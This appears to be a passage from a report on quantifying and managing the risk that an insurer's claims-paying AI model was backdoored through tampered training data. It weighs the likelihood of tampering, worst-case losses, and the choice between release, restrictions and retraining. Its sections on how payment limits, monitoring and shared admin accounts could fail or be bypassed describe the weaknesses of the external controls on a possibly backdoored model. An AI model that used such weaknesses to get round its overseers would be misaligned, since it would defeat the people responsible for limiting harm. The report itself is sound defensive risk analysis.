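The main argument for using a single probability is that it leads to consistent decisions. Suppose somebody offers the insurer two contracts, to be settled once investigators know whether the intruder tampered with the examples. The first pays the insurer £3,000 if there was no tampering and costs it £97,000 if there was, so it is worth taking if the probability of tampering is below 3 per cent. The second costs £2,000 if there was no tampering and pays £98,000 if there was, so it is worth taking if the probability is above 2 per cent. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one of them. But an insurer with a range of 0.2 to 7.1 per cent, which refused any contract that looked bad at either end, would turn down both, even though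 together they would pay £1,000 whether or not there was tampering.

This is a good objection to that decision rule, but a weaker objection to using ranges. An insurer that saw both contracts together could accept both without settling on a probability. The example does show that a range can leave a decision open, in which case somebody has to decide how much weight to give each end.

The argument for giving a range is that the insurer doesn't have the information needed to choose a single figure. It could use the ordinary midpoint of its range, nearly 4 per cent, or the proportional midpoint, about 1 per cent. The evidence favours neither, but the first gives an expected loss more than three times as large as the second. Touzet and colleagues favour quantifying AI risks where possible, but caution that people give too much weight to numbers, especially ones that look precise.

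Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands for similar reasons. Their scale has nine likelihood levels that differ by orders of magnitude, and the highest covers probabilities from one in ten to one in two. Broad bands help assessors agree and discourage them from claiming precision they don't have. The insurer's range lies wholly below the top band, but its upper end is roughly 40 times its lower end, which is too wide for a band that spans a factor of ten. Rounding it to one band would hide the disagreement between the consultant and the fraud investigator.

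Caputo and colleagues recommend quantitative estimates where modelling is possible, and descriptions of representative scenarios instead where the margins of error are unacceptably large. They don't define "unacceptably large". For a single release decision, the best test seems to be whether the options would rank differently at the two ends of the estimated range. If the same option is best throughout the range, the estimate is precise enough, even if the range is very wide.

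The insurer should therefore report the range. If the risk owner also asks for a best estimate, the assessor can give one but should explain how they chose it.

### How strong the knowledge is

A range can also be too narrow. If the panel had been the forensic consultant and two of her colleagues, all three might have answered between 2 and 4 per cent, and the calculation would have produced a much narrower range from the same evidence.

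The risk researcher Terje Aven recommends reporting a probability together with the strength of the knowledge behind it. The assessor asks whether the assumptions are reasonable, whether there are enough reliable data, whether experts agree, and whether people understand the process well enough to predict it. Knowledge is strong if the answer to all four is yes, and weak if assumptions are badly oversimplified, data are missing, experts disagree or the process is poorly understood. Cases in between are medium.

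By these criteria, the insurer has medium knowledge of the scan's false alarm rate, because the rate comes from a proper trial but one with only 20 clean models. It has weak knowledge of the starting probability, because there are almost no data and the experts' answers differ by a factor of ten. The starting probability also contributes most to the width of the final range, so the assessor should state low confidence in the estimate as a whole.

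A rating of this kind can't be used in a formula, and it is also a judgement, so two assessors could disagree about whether an assumption is reasonable. To make such disagreements easier to settle, Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors record the assumptions behind each estimate, the quality of the evidence, possible biases, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong. The spreadsheet they built for their method was still an early version in initial user testing when they published it, but the insurer could keep the same records in an ordinary document.

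Confidence and likelihood can change independently. If investigators identified the intruder as a known insurance fraud ring, the panel might agree on a starting probability of 20 per cent or more. Tampering would then look more likely, and the insurer would have better grounds for its estimate.

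## Estimating the worst-case impact

The insurer's range for the likelihood of tampering depends on guesses about an unidentified intruder. The insurer can estimate the possible loss with more confidence, because the loss depends largely on the assistant's permissions, which the insurer sets. A backdoor might make the assistant approve any claim, but the assistant can't pay one if the payment system doesn't accept its instructions.

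Touzet and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's capabilities, which are a source of risk, from the harm that follows when people use it in a particular setting. For example, a backdoor that would be a nuisance in an assistant that drafts letters would be a serious danger in one that sends money.

### From permissions to a dollar figure

Under the insurer's release plan, the assistant would handle about 1,000 claims a day and could pay up to $2,000 on each without human approval. If nobody noticed a backdoor for 20 days, the most the assistant could wrongly pay out is

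1,000 claims a day × $2,000 per claim × 20 days = $40 million.

Cutting the limit to $200 would reduce this to $4 million. The insurer could do that without learning more about the intrusion, although more claims would have to wait for a person.

A limit works only if the assistant can't override it. A backdoor might make the assistant disregard an instruction never to pay more than $2,000, so the payment software has to reject larger amounts. The security team also has to confirm that the intruder could not alter that software. The figure of 1,000 claims is only a forecast of normal business, and a fraud ring could exceed it by sending in extra claims or splitting one claim for $2,000 into ten for $200. A cap on the total the assistant can pay in a day would limit the loss in either case.

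The time until discovery is harder to estimate, since staff might find a wrong payment only by chance. If they recheck a random 2 per cent of payments and always recognise a wrong one, the assistant will make 50 wrong payments on average before staff catch one, at a cost of up to $100,000. Spreading the fraud over a longer period doesn't help the fraudster, because the average is still 50 payments. But if staff recognise only one wrong payment in ten, the average rises to 500 payments and the cost to as much as $1 million. The insurer has never measured how often its staff recognise wrong payments, so it assumes that they miss all of them until the finance team next reconciles payments with claim files, which happens at least every 20 days.

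The $40 million estimate also depends on the insurer stopping the assistant the day it discovers the problem. Each extra day could add $2 million, so a two-day delay could bring the total to $44 million. Delays are likely if only one manager can order a shutdown, or if the claims department has no other way to handle 1,000 claims a day.

A worst-case estimate should assume that the insurer recovers none of the money, because fraudsters have a strong incentive to move it quickly. If the insurer did recover 30 per cent, its final loss would be $28 million.

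Finally, every copy of the assistant can fail at once. A dishonest claims handler can approve only the claims on their own desk, but all copies of the assistant have the same weights and so the same backdoor. Dividing the work among ten copies would not reduce the $40 million, and having one copy check another's payments would add little protection. Ordinary software can fail in the same way, as when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world in July 2024. Defence Online (2026) reports that the UK government has since drawn on that outage for a new category of national risk, "digital resilience failure".

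### Losses outside the $40 million

The calculation covers only money that the assistant wrongly pays out. A backdoor could also cause losses that a payment limit does little or nothing to reduce.

| Loss | What mainly determines its size | Effect of cutting the limit to $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | Payment limit, number of claims, time until shutdown | Falls from $40 million to $4 million |
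| Wrongly refused claims | Whether the assistant can refuse a claim without human approval | None |
| Leaked records | How many records the assistant can read, and where it can send them | None |
| Legal penalties | The law, the number of people harmed, what the insurer knew beforehand | Small |
| Lost trust | Publicity, and how the insurer treats the people affected | Small |

Wrongly refused claims are easy to overlook because the insurer keeps the money, so its accounts show no loss. The assistant would handle 20,000 claims over 20 days. A customer owed $30,000 for a damaged house could lose far more than the insurer would on any single wrong payment. The insurer can limit this harm by requiring a person to confirm every refusal.

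The damage from a leak depends on what the assistant can read. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British security think tank, describes a breach at the South Korean retailer Coupang that exposed data from 33.7 million customer accounts. The company had reportedly failed to revoke all of a former engineer's access. In the worst case, the insurer's assistant would leak every customer's records if it can look up any customer, but 20,000 files over 20 days if it can open only the file for the claim it is processing.

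Legal penalties may not depend on the number of claims. Under the EU's data protection law, for example, the largest fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Lost trust is even harder to value, and no permission setting can cap it.

An assessor who leaves these losses out of the total in effect values them at zero. Wisakanto and colleagues use their order-of-magnitude bands for severity as well as likelihood. The assessor could do the same, for instance by putting legal penalties at between $1 million and $10 million and explaining why. If even a range would be a guess, it is better to list the loss without a figure than to hide it inside the $40 million.

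### The reasonable worst case

An assessor can always make a worst case worse by assuming that discovery takes longer, so they need a rule for where to stop. The UK government faces the same problem with its National Risk Register, the public version of its assessment of the country's most serious risks. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a reasonable worst case as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes, so that preparation is proportionate to the threat. For a pandemic, the government assumes in the register that half the population falls ill, while acknowledging that the real share could be higher or lower.

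A reasonable worst case is smaller than the largest loss anyone can imagine. If nobody noticed the insurer's backdoor for a year, the assistant could wrongly pay out $730 million. But the finance team would have to miss the problem in about 18 reconciliations in a row, so an assessor can reasonably exclude that case as highly unlikely.

The worst-case loss is also much larger than the average loss. If tampering always cost $40 million, the insurer's likelihood range would give an average loss of between $80,000 and $2.84 million. No single release would cost an amount in that range, because the insurer would lose either nothing or $40 million. The average is useful for comparing options, but not for working out how much money the insurer might need.

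The register rates each risk by its most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. The insurer could use the same rule. A leak of medical records would then count as severe even if the assistant paid out very little, whereas averaging the ratings for the leak and the payouts would make the leak look moderate.

*Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 report by a UK House of Lords committee, calls the government's reasonable worst case a subjective judgement that falls somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one. That subjectivity is hard to avoid, but the report also found that officials made these judgements largely in private, with little independent challenge. At the insurer, the people who built the assistant should not be the only ones to decide which losses are plausible.

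In *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to the same committee, Hilton argued that reasonable worst cases and capped five-point scales understate the gravest risks. On a capped scale, a loss ten times larger than the top threshold gets the same score as one just above it. Hilton also claimed that planners based their influenza scenario on what was challenging yet reasonable to plan for, not only on how bad influenza could be. An insurer would repeat this mistake if it set its worst-case estimate at $40 million because its reserves could cover that amount.

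The 2015 edition of the UK government's *National risk register of civil emergencies* called for a "challenging" version of each scenario. The 2026 guide calls for the worst plausible version, which is stricter wording, but it still requires someone to judge what is plausible.

Considering scenarios one at a time can also hide the danger of several happening together. A Lords committee warned that the UK might be ready for mass flooding or fuel shortages but not for emergencies that coincide or set each other off (The National, *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'*, 2026). The insurer might have to shut down its assistant in the week after a storm, when claims peak. Its worst case would then include thousands of customers waiting for money as well as the wrong payments.

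Even a well-chosen worst case is useless if nobody acts on it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* found that all four UK governments knew up to 80 per cent of the population could be infected in the reasonable worst case, with very significant loss of life. They still failed to take the necessary steps, and the Inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month".

### Extreme values in every factor

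The $40 million estimate combines three severe assumptions: the assistant wrongly pays every claim, it pays the full $2,000 each time, and nobody notices for 20 days. In a less extreme case, a fraud ring might submit 50 claims a day for $800 each and go unnoticed for five days. The table shows how the $40 million changes when the assessor varies one assumption at a time.

| Factor | Value used for $40 million | Less extreme value | Total with only this change |
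|---|---|---|---|
| Claims wrongly paid per day | 1,000 | 50 | $2 million |
| Payment per claim | $2,000 | $800 | $16 million |
| Days until discovery | 20 | 5 | $10 million |

All three changes together reduce the loss from $40 million to $200,000, a factor of 200. If each extreme value had a one-in-ten chance and the three were independent, they would all occur together only once in a thousand cases. If an assessor reports $40 million without listing these assumptions, the risk owner cannot tell how cautious the figure is.

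The factors are probably related, but it is hard to say in which direction. If the assistant suddenly started paying out $2 million a day that the insurer did not owe, the finance team would probably notice well before day 20, which makes the combination less likely. But a skilled intruder might choose both a common trigger and a way to avoid attention, which makes it more likely.

Hidden extremes also distort comparisons between precautions. In the worst case, cutting the payment limit from $2,000 to $200 saves $36 million. Against the smaller fraud ring, it saves only $150,000, reducing the loss from $200,000 to $50,000, assuming the ring doesn't submit more claims to make up the difference. The risk owner might accept a lot of extra work for staff to save $36 million, but very little to save $150,000.

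Using severe values can be justified. The insurer keeps $40 million as its reasonable worst case because it can't yet defend a lower figure. It doesn't know what the intruder wanted or how well its staff would spot wrong payments. It should present the amount as the most the assistant could wrongly pay in 20 days, state the three assumptions, and show the $200,000 case beside it.

### Value at risk and expected loss in the tail

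Financial firms have more formal ways to describe severe losses. Value at risk is the loss that a firm will not exceed with a stated probability over a stated period. If L is the loss and α is that probability, it is

VaR(α) = the smallest amount x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ α.

EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to cover their value at risk at 99.5 per cent over one year, so this insurer's actuaries may well suggest the same measure for the assistant.

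Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, which at the 99.5 per cent level means the worst 0.5 per cent. Value at risk gives only the loss at which those cases begin, so it doesn't show how much worse they could be.

Both measures need a probability distribution for the loss. Banks can estimate one from years of market prices, and insurers can do the same for car accidents from past claims. There is no comparable record of losses from assistants with backdoors. The actuaries could make up a simple distribution in which the insurer loses $40 million if somebody tampered with the examples and nothing otherwise, but the results would then depend almost entirely on the probability of tampering.

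Suppose there are 1,000 insurers in the same position. At the bottom of the likelihood range, 0.2 per cent, two of them lose $40 million and the rest lose nothing. The worst 0.5 per cent are five insurers, those two and three that lose nothing, so value at risk is zero and expected loss in the tail is $16 million. At the top of the range, 7.1 per cent, 71 insurers lose $40 million, including all of the worst five, so both measures are $40 million.

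Value at risk thus jumps from zero to $40 million as the probability of tampering passes 0.5 per cent, which is well inside the insurer's range. At the bottom of that range, value at risk would stay at zero even if the possible loss were $400 million instead of $40 million, whereas expected loss in the tail would rise tenfold to $160 million. Expected loss in the tail is therefore the better measure here, but it still doesn't make up for the missing probability distribution. The insurer would learn more from stating its worst case and its likelihood range separately than from combining them into either measure.

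### The dispute over worst-case reasoning

A possible loss of $40 million sounds like a strong argument against releasing the assistant even if the chance of tampering is one in a billion, because the amount does not reflect that chance. In a 2002 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "probability neglect" for focusing on how bad an outcome would be and paying too little attention to how likely it is. He argued that people do this when an outcome arouses strong emotions.

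Schneier, a security specialist, made a related objection in a 2010 essay. He argued that worst-case thinking considers only one side of the costs and benefits, and that people can use it to support opposite conclusions. One person can oppose a nuclear power station because it might melt down, and another can demand one because society might collapse without electricity. At the insurer, someone who wants to delay can point to the $40 million, while someone who wants to release can describe a growing backlog in which families wait months for money to repair their homes and the regulator steps in. Each worst case is a reason to avoid one of the options, so the insurer can't choose without asking how likely each worst case is.

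Defenders of worst-case reasoning reply that averages are misleading when a loss would be ruinous. A company can make up for a bad year with several good ones, but only if it survives the bad year. If it takes a 2 per cent risk of bankruptcy on each of 35 separate releases, it has slightly less than an even chance of surviving them all, however profitable the average release is. Sunstein partly agrees. In his later work he supports extra precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harm, provided that people also consider the drawbacks of the precautions.

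Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. They also point out that today's AI models are too opaque to offer strong guarantees of this kind. The insurer's guarantee would therefore have to come from outside the model, for example from payment software that stops the assistant at a daily limit. The insurer could use its worst case to set that limit, then consider how likely the remaining possible losses are.

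This reply works only for losses that are ruinous or irreversible, and people can apply both words too broadly. Delay is also irreversible, in the sense that a family who needed money in July can't go back and receive it then. Whether $40 million is ruinous depends on the insurer's finances. If it has $30 million of capital to spare, it has good reason to refuse to risk a $40 million loss, even an unlikely one, and to treat a $4 million loss as an ordinary business risk. If it has $2 billion to spare, it has no such reason to ignore how likely wrong payments are. A leak of medical records is irreversible however much capital the insurer has, because the records can't be made private again.

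## Choosing between release, restricted release, delay and retraining

The insurer now has a range for the likelihood of tampering and a worst-case loss for releasing the assistant as planned. It could instead release the assistant with tighter limits, wait, retrain it, or return to an older version. These options differ in whether they change the likelihood, the loss or only the cost.

### What each option changes

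Suppose the assistant saves the insurer $30 on each claim, or $30,000 a day. A full release gives the insurer all of that saving, but leaves the probability of tampering at 0.2 to 7.1 per cent and the worst-case loss at $40 million.

In a restricted release, the payment software would pay no more than $200 on a claim without human approval, and no more than $200,000 a day in total. Tampering would be just as likely, but the worst-case loss would fall to $4 million. Staff would have to handle the larger claims, which would reduce the benefit by a third, or $300,000 over 30 days.

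A fraudster can't exploit the assistant during a delay, but the probability of tampering and the loss it would cause after release stay the same unless someone learns something in the meantime. Thirty days of delay would cost $900,000 in lost benefit, three times as much as the restrictions, so the insurer should delay only if it has a specific use for the time.

Retraining from the offline copy is one such use. It would take 30 days and $300,000 of engineering and testing, and the lost benefit would bring the total cost to $1.2 million. Retraining would remove the effects of any tampering, provided the copy is clean and the intruder reached nothing else that goes into training.

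Rollback means returning to an earlier version of a model. It is often the quickest remedy for a system already in use, because the older version exists and staff know how it behaves. The insurer has not released anything yet, but its engineers may have kept a trial version from before the intrusion. They would need to confirm that it predates the intruder's first possible access and that nobody has changed the stored weights. It may also have faults that the engineers have since fixed. If its weaker performance cost the insurer less than about $300,000, the older version would be better than a restricted release anywhere in the likelihood range.

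Not deploying a system also does harm. Caputo and colleagues argue that risk managers should count the benefits people lose when a developer withholds a system. But they find those benefits hard to measure and compare with risks, so they want standards to focus on harm until methods improve. That is understandable for a general-purpose model that might one day help cure a disease. The insurer can at least start from its $30 per claim, although this leaves out the value of a quick payment to a customer with a damaged house. If that were worth another $30 per claim, restrictions would cost $600,000 and retraining $2.1 million.

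### Expected cost and break-even probability

The expected cost of an option is the average cost if the same decision came up many times. Let p be the probability of tampering, and assume pessimistically that a tampered assistant always causes the full loss. In millions of dollars, the expected costs are

full release: 40p

restricted release: 0.3 + 4p

retraining: 1.2

| Option | Expected cost at 0.2% | Expected cost at 7.1% |
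|---|---|---|
| Full release | $0.07 million | $2.84 million |
| Restricted release | $0.31 million | $0.58 million |
| Retraining from the offline copy | $1.20 million | $1.20 million |

(The lowest figure uses the unrounded probability of 0.18 per cent. Rounding to 0.2 per cent first gives $0.08 million.)

The break-even probability is the probability of tampering, p, at which two options have the same expected cost. Full and restricted release break even when 40p = 0.3 + 4p, which gives p = 0.83 per cent. Restricted release and retraining break even when 0.3 + 4p = 1.2, which gives p = 22.5 per cent. Restricted release therefore has the lowest expected cost when p is between 0.83 and 22.5 per cent.

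The insurer's range starts below the lower of these figures and ends well short of the higher one. On expected cost alone, the insurer can therefore rule out delaying the release to retrain, and must choose between full and restricted release. If the risk owner wants to use a single probability, restricted release is the better choice whether they use the proportional midpoint (about 1 per cent), the simulated average (2.4 per cent) or the ordinary midpoint (nearly 4 per cent).

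This result depends heavily on the $40 million figure. If the likely culprit were the smaller fraud ring, which would steal $200,000, full release would have an expected cost of at most about $14,000, far less than the $300,000 cost of restrictions. Even at 7.1 per cent, restrictions that remove nine-tenths of the loss save more than they cost only if tampering would otherwise cost more than about $4.7 million. A risk owner with good evidence that staff would stop a fraud within two days could reasonably choose full release.

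Other inputs matter less. Doubling the benefit per claim raises the break-even between full and restricted release to 1.7 per cent, still well inside the range. The estimated cost of retraining might be too low, because the offline copy may not be clean. If one in ten tampered datasets also had a tampered offline copy, the expected cost of retraining at the top of the range would rise to about $1.48 million.

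### Minimax regret

The insurer can't choose by comparing expected costs, because it has only a range of probabilities and no option is cheapest throughout that range. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews how researchers choose policies from uncertain evidence and describes two main approaches. The Bayesian approach assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and chooses the option with the best average result. The minimax approach uses no probabilities and chooses the option whose worst result is least bad.

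An option's regret is the difference between its cost and the cost of the best available option. If the probability of tampering is 7.1 per cent, full release costs $2.84 million and restricted release, the best option, costs $0.58 million, so full release has a regret of $2.26 million. If the probability is 0.2 per cent, full release is the best option, and the regret is $0.24 million for restricted release and $1.13 million for retraining. These are the largest regrets for each option. Under the minimax regret rule, the preferred option is the one whose largest regret is smallest, which here is restricted release.

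Opocher pictures worst-case regret as the largest bill a policymaker would face if they had to compensate people for every wrong decision. By choosing restrictions, the insurer keeps that bill to $0.24 million.

The two methods can lead to different choices. Suppose the assessor's best estimate is 0.5 per cent, but the evidence can't exclude 7.1 per cent. Full release then has the lower expected cost, at $0.20 million compared with $0.32 million for restricted release, but minimax regret still leads to restricted release. The decision is whether to pay an extra $0.12 million, on average, for protection against a bad estimate of the probability. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) considers minimax regret a reasonable choice when it is difficult to settle on a prior (a starting probability). The insurer has this difficulty, since its experts' answers differed by a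 factor of ten.

But minimax regret is sensitive to the ends of the range. If the top of the insurer's range were below about 1.5 per cent, full release would have the smaller maximum regret. An assessor who widens the range out of caution can therefore change the result.

The result also depends on what the assessor treats as uncertain. The calculation above uses everything the insurer has learned about the probability. An assessor could ignore that evidence and consider only the two possible facts, that somebody tampered with the examples or that nobody did:

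| Option | Cost if tampered | Cost if clean | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | $40 million | $0 | $38.8 million |
| Restricted release | $4.3 million | $0.3 million | $3.1 million |
| Retraining | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

Retraining is now the minimax regret choice, and would be even if the chance of tampering were one in a billion. Opocher notes the common criticism that the worst case behind a minimax answer is often implausible, and suggests recalculating the answer using only the possibilities that remain after the data come in. Calculating regrets over the range of 0.2 to 7.1 per cent does much the same, so that version is better for the insurer.

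In a discussion of medical treatment, *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) warns that minimising regret, making the worst outcome as good as possible and assigning a probability distribution generally lead to different decisions, so the choice among them is subjective. The assessor should therefore name the method before calculating, and show the risk owner where another method would give a different answer.

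*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) explains that when either of two options might be better, randomising between them gives the smallest maximum regret. If the options' largest regrets are A and B, the best mixture reduces the maximum to AB/(A + B). The insurer would choose full release with a probability of about 9 per cent, and its largest regret would fall from $0.24 million to $0.21 million. This refinement is less useful in practice, because few boards would decide a security question at random for a reduction of $30,000.

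The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk distinguishes pessimism from caution. Pessimistic people give bad outcomes a higher probability than the evidence supports, while cautious people avoid options that could turn out very badly, even if they must give up some benefit. The insurer's assumption that tampering always causes the full loss is pessimistic, and minimax regret is cautious. An assessor who uses both may be allowing for the same worry twice and should tell the risk owner.

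### Whether another check is worth its price

For $50,000, the insurer's engineers could compare the training data with the offline copy, read every difference and look for an explanation. That information is worth the amount by which it lowers the expected cost of the decision. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the value of perfect information, which removes all uncertainty, from the value of sample information, which comes from a particular study and usually leaves some uncertainty. A study is worth doing if its sample information is worth more than the study costs.

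Information that can't change a decision has no value for making it. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, derive this for a company that monitors an AI agent. If the company can't adjust its repairs to what an evaluation finds, the evaluation is worth nothing, however many cases it covers. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) similarly argues that better measurement for choosing between models justifies its expense only if it changes a sufficiently valuable deployment.

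Suppose first that the comparison would show for certain whether somebody had altered the data. The insurer would choose full release at no extra cost if the data were clean and retrain for $1.2 million if they were not, so its expected cost would be $1.2p million. At the bottom of the range for p, that is almost nothing, compared with $0.07 million for the best option without the comparison, so the information is worth about $0.07 million. At the top, it is $0.09 million compared with $0.58 million, so the information is worth about $0.50 million. Both values exceed the comparison's $50,000 price, but they are upper limits, because no check can be worth more than perfect information, as *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* explains for medical tests.

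The comparison would not fully settle the question. It can miss tampering if the intruder also reached the offline copy or the exact training file is gone, and it raises a false alarm whenever nobody can explain a legitimate change. The table shows the comparison's value at different levels of accuracy.

| Share of tampering found | False alarm rate | Value at 0.2% | Value at 7.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
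| 100% | 0% | $69,000 | $499,000 |
| 95% | 5% | $45,000 | $305,000 |
| 80% | 10% | $21,000 | $93,000 |

The bottom right figure can be derived from a hypothetical group of 1,000 insurers, each with a 7.1 per cent chance of tampering. The comparison detects tampering at 57 of the 71 insurers whose data intruders altered and misses it at 14. It also wrongly flags 93 of the 929 whose data are clean. The 850 insurers that pass still have a 1.7 per cent chance of tampering, which is above the break-even of 0.83 per cent, so they keep their restrictions. The 150 that fail have a 38 per cent chance, which is above 22.5 per cent, so they retrain. The average cost falls from $584,000 to $492,000, a saving of about $93,000 when calculated from the unrounded costs.

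At the bottom of the range, a comparison this weak isn't worth its price. An alarm would raise the probability only to 1.4 per cent, which would justify restrictions but not retraining. The engineers should therefore find out cheaply how good the comparison would be before starting it. If the copy stayed offline for all 40 days and the file used in training still exists, the comparison probably belongs near the top of the table. If either condition fails, the insurer may do better to spend the $50,000 on something else.

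The figures at the bottom of the range also assume that the insurer would otherwise choose full release. If it would instead restrict the release because it can't rule out a 7.1 per cent probability of tampering, a good comparison is worth more, since a clean result would let it lift the restrictions. A clean result from the comparison that finds 95 per cent of tampering would narrow the range to between 0.01 and 0.4 per cent, which is entirely below the break-even point.

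Waiting for the result also costs money. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, a paper on testing toxic chemicals, weighs how long a test takes as well as its cost and accuracy. The insurer would lose $30,000 a day if it kept the assistant switched off in the meantime. About eight days of waiting would cancel out the net value of the 95 per cent comparison, even at the top of the range. The engineers can avoid most of this cost by doing the comparison during a restricted release.

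### Limits that expected cost does not set

Expected cost treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a larger chance of a small one, and it ignores who bears the loss. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, explains in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* why it does not rely on expected cost alone. It describes three kinds of criteria that regulators use, and finds fault with each:

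- An equity-based criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, usually through a fixed limit. It can lead to decisions based on worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality.
- A utility-based criterion compares the benefits of a precaution with its cost. It sets no upper limit on the risk that somebody may have to bear.
- A technology-based criterion requires the best available controls. It often ignores whether they are worth their cost.

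HSE combines all three. It treats risks above a certain level as unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases, and risks below a lower level as broadly acceptable. People may tolerate a risk between the two levels for the sake of its benefits if those responsible have properly assessed it, have reduced it as far as reasonably practicable, and review it periodically.

The insurer could set a fixed limit of its own, such as refusing any release that could lose more than its spare capital. With $30 million in spare capital, it would reject full release even at the bottom of the range, where full release has the lowest expected cost. It could still accept restricted release. If it sets the limit only after the intrusion, it should explain its reasoning.

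In the middle zone, the test for leaving out a precaution is stricter than a comparison of expected costs. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable") takes its definition from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The person responsible must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE also quotes a judgment that gives cost less weight as the risk grows.

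Suppose that having a person confirm every refused claim would cost the insurer $200,000 and spare customers $150,000 of expected harm. The insurer would reject this precaution if it compared only expected costs, but would adopt it under the ALARP test, because a cost one-third higher than the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. British law applies this test to health and safety rather than to insurance claims, so the insurer would be using its reasoning voluntarily.

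A precaution can also move harm from one group to another. HSE gives the example of a workshop whose extractor fans clear the air for its workers but may increase the risk to people living nearby. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, from HSE, states that when a measure transfers risk to other people, the added risk should count against its benefits. If restrictions leave hundreds of customers waiting for staff to approve their claims, the assessor should subtract that harm from the benefit of avoiding fraud.

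### Harm to people who did not accept the risk

The insurer's owners stand to gain from the assistant and bear the cost of wrong payments. A customer whose claim it wrongly refuses did not agree to the risk, and may not know that an intruder had access to the training data. Expected cost does not distinguish between the two, but HSE suggests a stricter limit for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for the good of society. Their limit is one death in 10,000 a year, compared with one in 1,000 for workers. HSE describes these figures as guidelines and says they rarely decide a case, because public concern usually matters more.

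The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how expected value can miss fairness. One option exposes a single person to a 90 per cent chance of death, and another exposes 100 people to a 1 per cent chance each. The first has the lower expected number of deaths (0.9 compared with 1), but many people would still choose the second because it does not condemn one individual. A backdoor that made the system refuse claims from one town or ethnic group would raise the same objection, even if it cost customers less in total than ordinary errors spread across everyone.

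An absolute right not to be exposed to risk would be unworkable because it would forbid driving in any town where other people live. The encyclopedia's entry suggests treating the right as one that other considerations can override, for instance when the risk is part of a fair system that also benefits the person exposed. The insurer's customers do benefit from faster payments. The insurer could strengthen its case by letting them choose a human handler, confirming every refusal, and compensating anyone the assistant harms. It should not justify expected harm to customers by pointing to its own savings.

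### When restrictions fail to cap the loss

The case for restricted release assumes that the restrictions reduce the worst-case loss from $40 million to $4 million. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes how safety engineering ranks precautions, with changes to the product itself first, then guards and protective devices, then instructions to users. Guards rank below product changes because even well-designed guards can fail, and people can get around them. Retraining ranks above a payment limit because it changes the assistant itself, while the limit is a guard.

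Let c be the chance that the limit fails completely if somebody has tampered with the assistant. The expected cost of restricted release, in millions of dollars, becomes

0.3 + p(4 + 36c).

At the top of the likelihood range, this exceeds the $1.2 million cost of retraining when c is above about 24 per cent. The insurer could therefore justify choosing restrictions over retraining with an imperfect payment limit, but not with one that fails a quarter of the time.

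The limit could fail in several ways. The intruder may have altered the payment software. Staff may approve every large payment the assistant recommends without reading the claim, so a fraudster could get around the limit by asking for more than $200. An engineer might raise the limit for a week to clear a backlog and forget to lower it.

Adding safeguards helps only if they fail independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failure. A single fire could destroy all three, so the chance that they all fail is higher than one in a billion. If the same administrator account controls the insurer's payment limit, its fraud alerts and its shutdown switch, an intruder with that account can disable them all.

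A payment limit doesn't prevent leaked records or wrongly refused claims, so the insurer needs separate restrictions for these, such as blocking the assistant from sending data outside the company. Caputo and colleagues conclude that if attackers can remove or bypass a system's safeguards, and the risk without them is intolerable, nobody should deploy the system. So if the insurer can't enforce the restrictions outside the assistant, it should retrain the assistant or delay release.

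### A recommendation with conditions

For this insurer, the assessor can recommend a restricted release for 30 days, with the comparison starting at once. Restricted release has the lowest maximum regret, costs the least over most of the range, and keeps the loss within the insurer's capital. The assessor should state that the recommendation holds only while the payment limits work, a person confirms every refusal, and the assistant can open only the claim file it needs.

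Monitoring has to be able to detect fraud, so staff should recheck a random sample of payments and look for clusters of claims with similar wording, the same bank account or the same repair firm. The insurer should also plant some wrong payments to measure how often its checkers notice them. Different checkers can give very different results. Zhang and Esposito studied 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI agent, and found that two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter reviewer joined, the agent seemed to stop improving, although it hadn't. The insurer should therefore give some claims to more than one checker, so that it doesn't mistake a change of staff for a change in the assistant.

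The recommendation also needs an expiry date, because the assistant, the claims and the fraudsters will change after the evidence is collected. Zhang and Esposito estimated that after about five weeks, the uncertainty in an evaluation of their agent was as large as the biggest change they had seen from a software update. They call the estimate imprecise, and it comes from one agent, so it doesn't prove that 30 days is right for the insurer. But it does suggest that a recommendation made in October shouldn't still be in force the following summer without review.

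On day 30, the assistant's permission to pay claims should lapse automatically unless the risk owner renews it. A month without problems under the $200 limit is not enough reason to lift the restrictions. It is weak evidence that the assistant has no backdoor, because a fraudster who could use one might wait for the $2,000 limit to return.

Each renewal costs another $300,000. The engineers could retrain the assistant from the offline copy for the same amount while the restricted version keeps working, so the insurer should start retraining as soon as it expects to need a renewal.

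The assessor should also name in advance the findings that would change the recommendation:

| Finding | What the insurer does |
|---|---|
| The comparison reveals altered examples | Stops the assistant and retrains it on corrected data |
| The comparison explains every difference, and the top of the likelihood range falls below 0.5% | Lifts the restrictions |
| The intruder could have changed the payment software | Stops the assistant until engineers have rebuilt that software |
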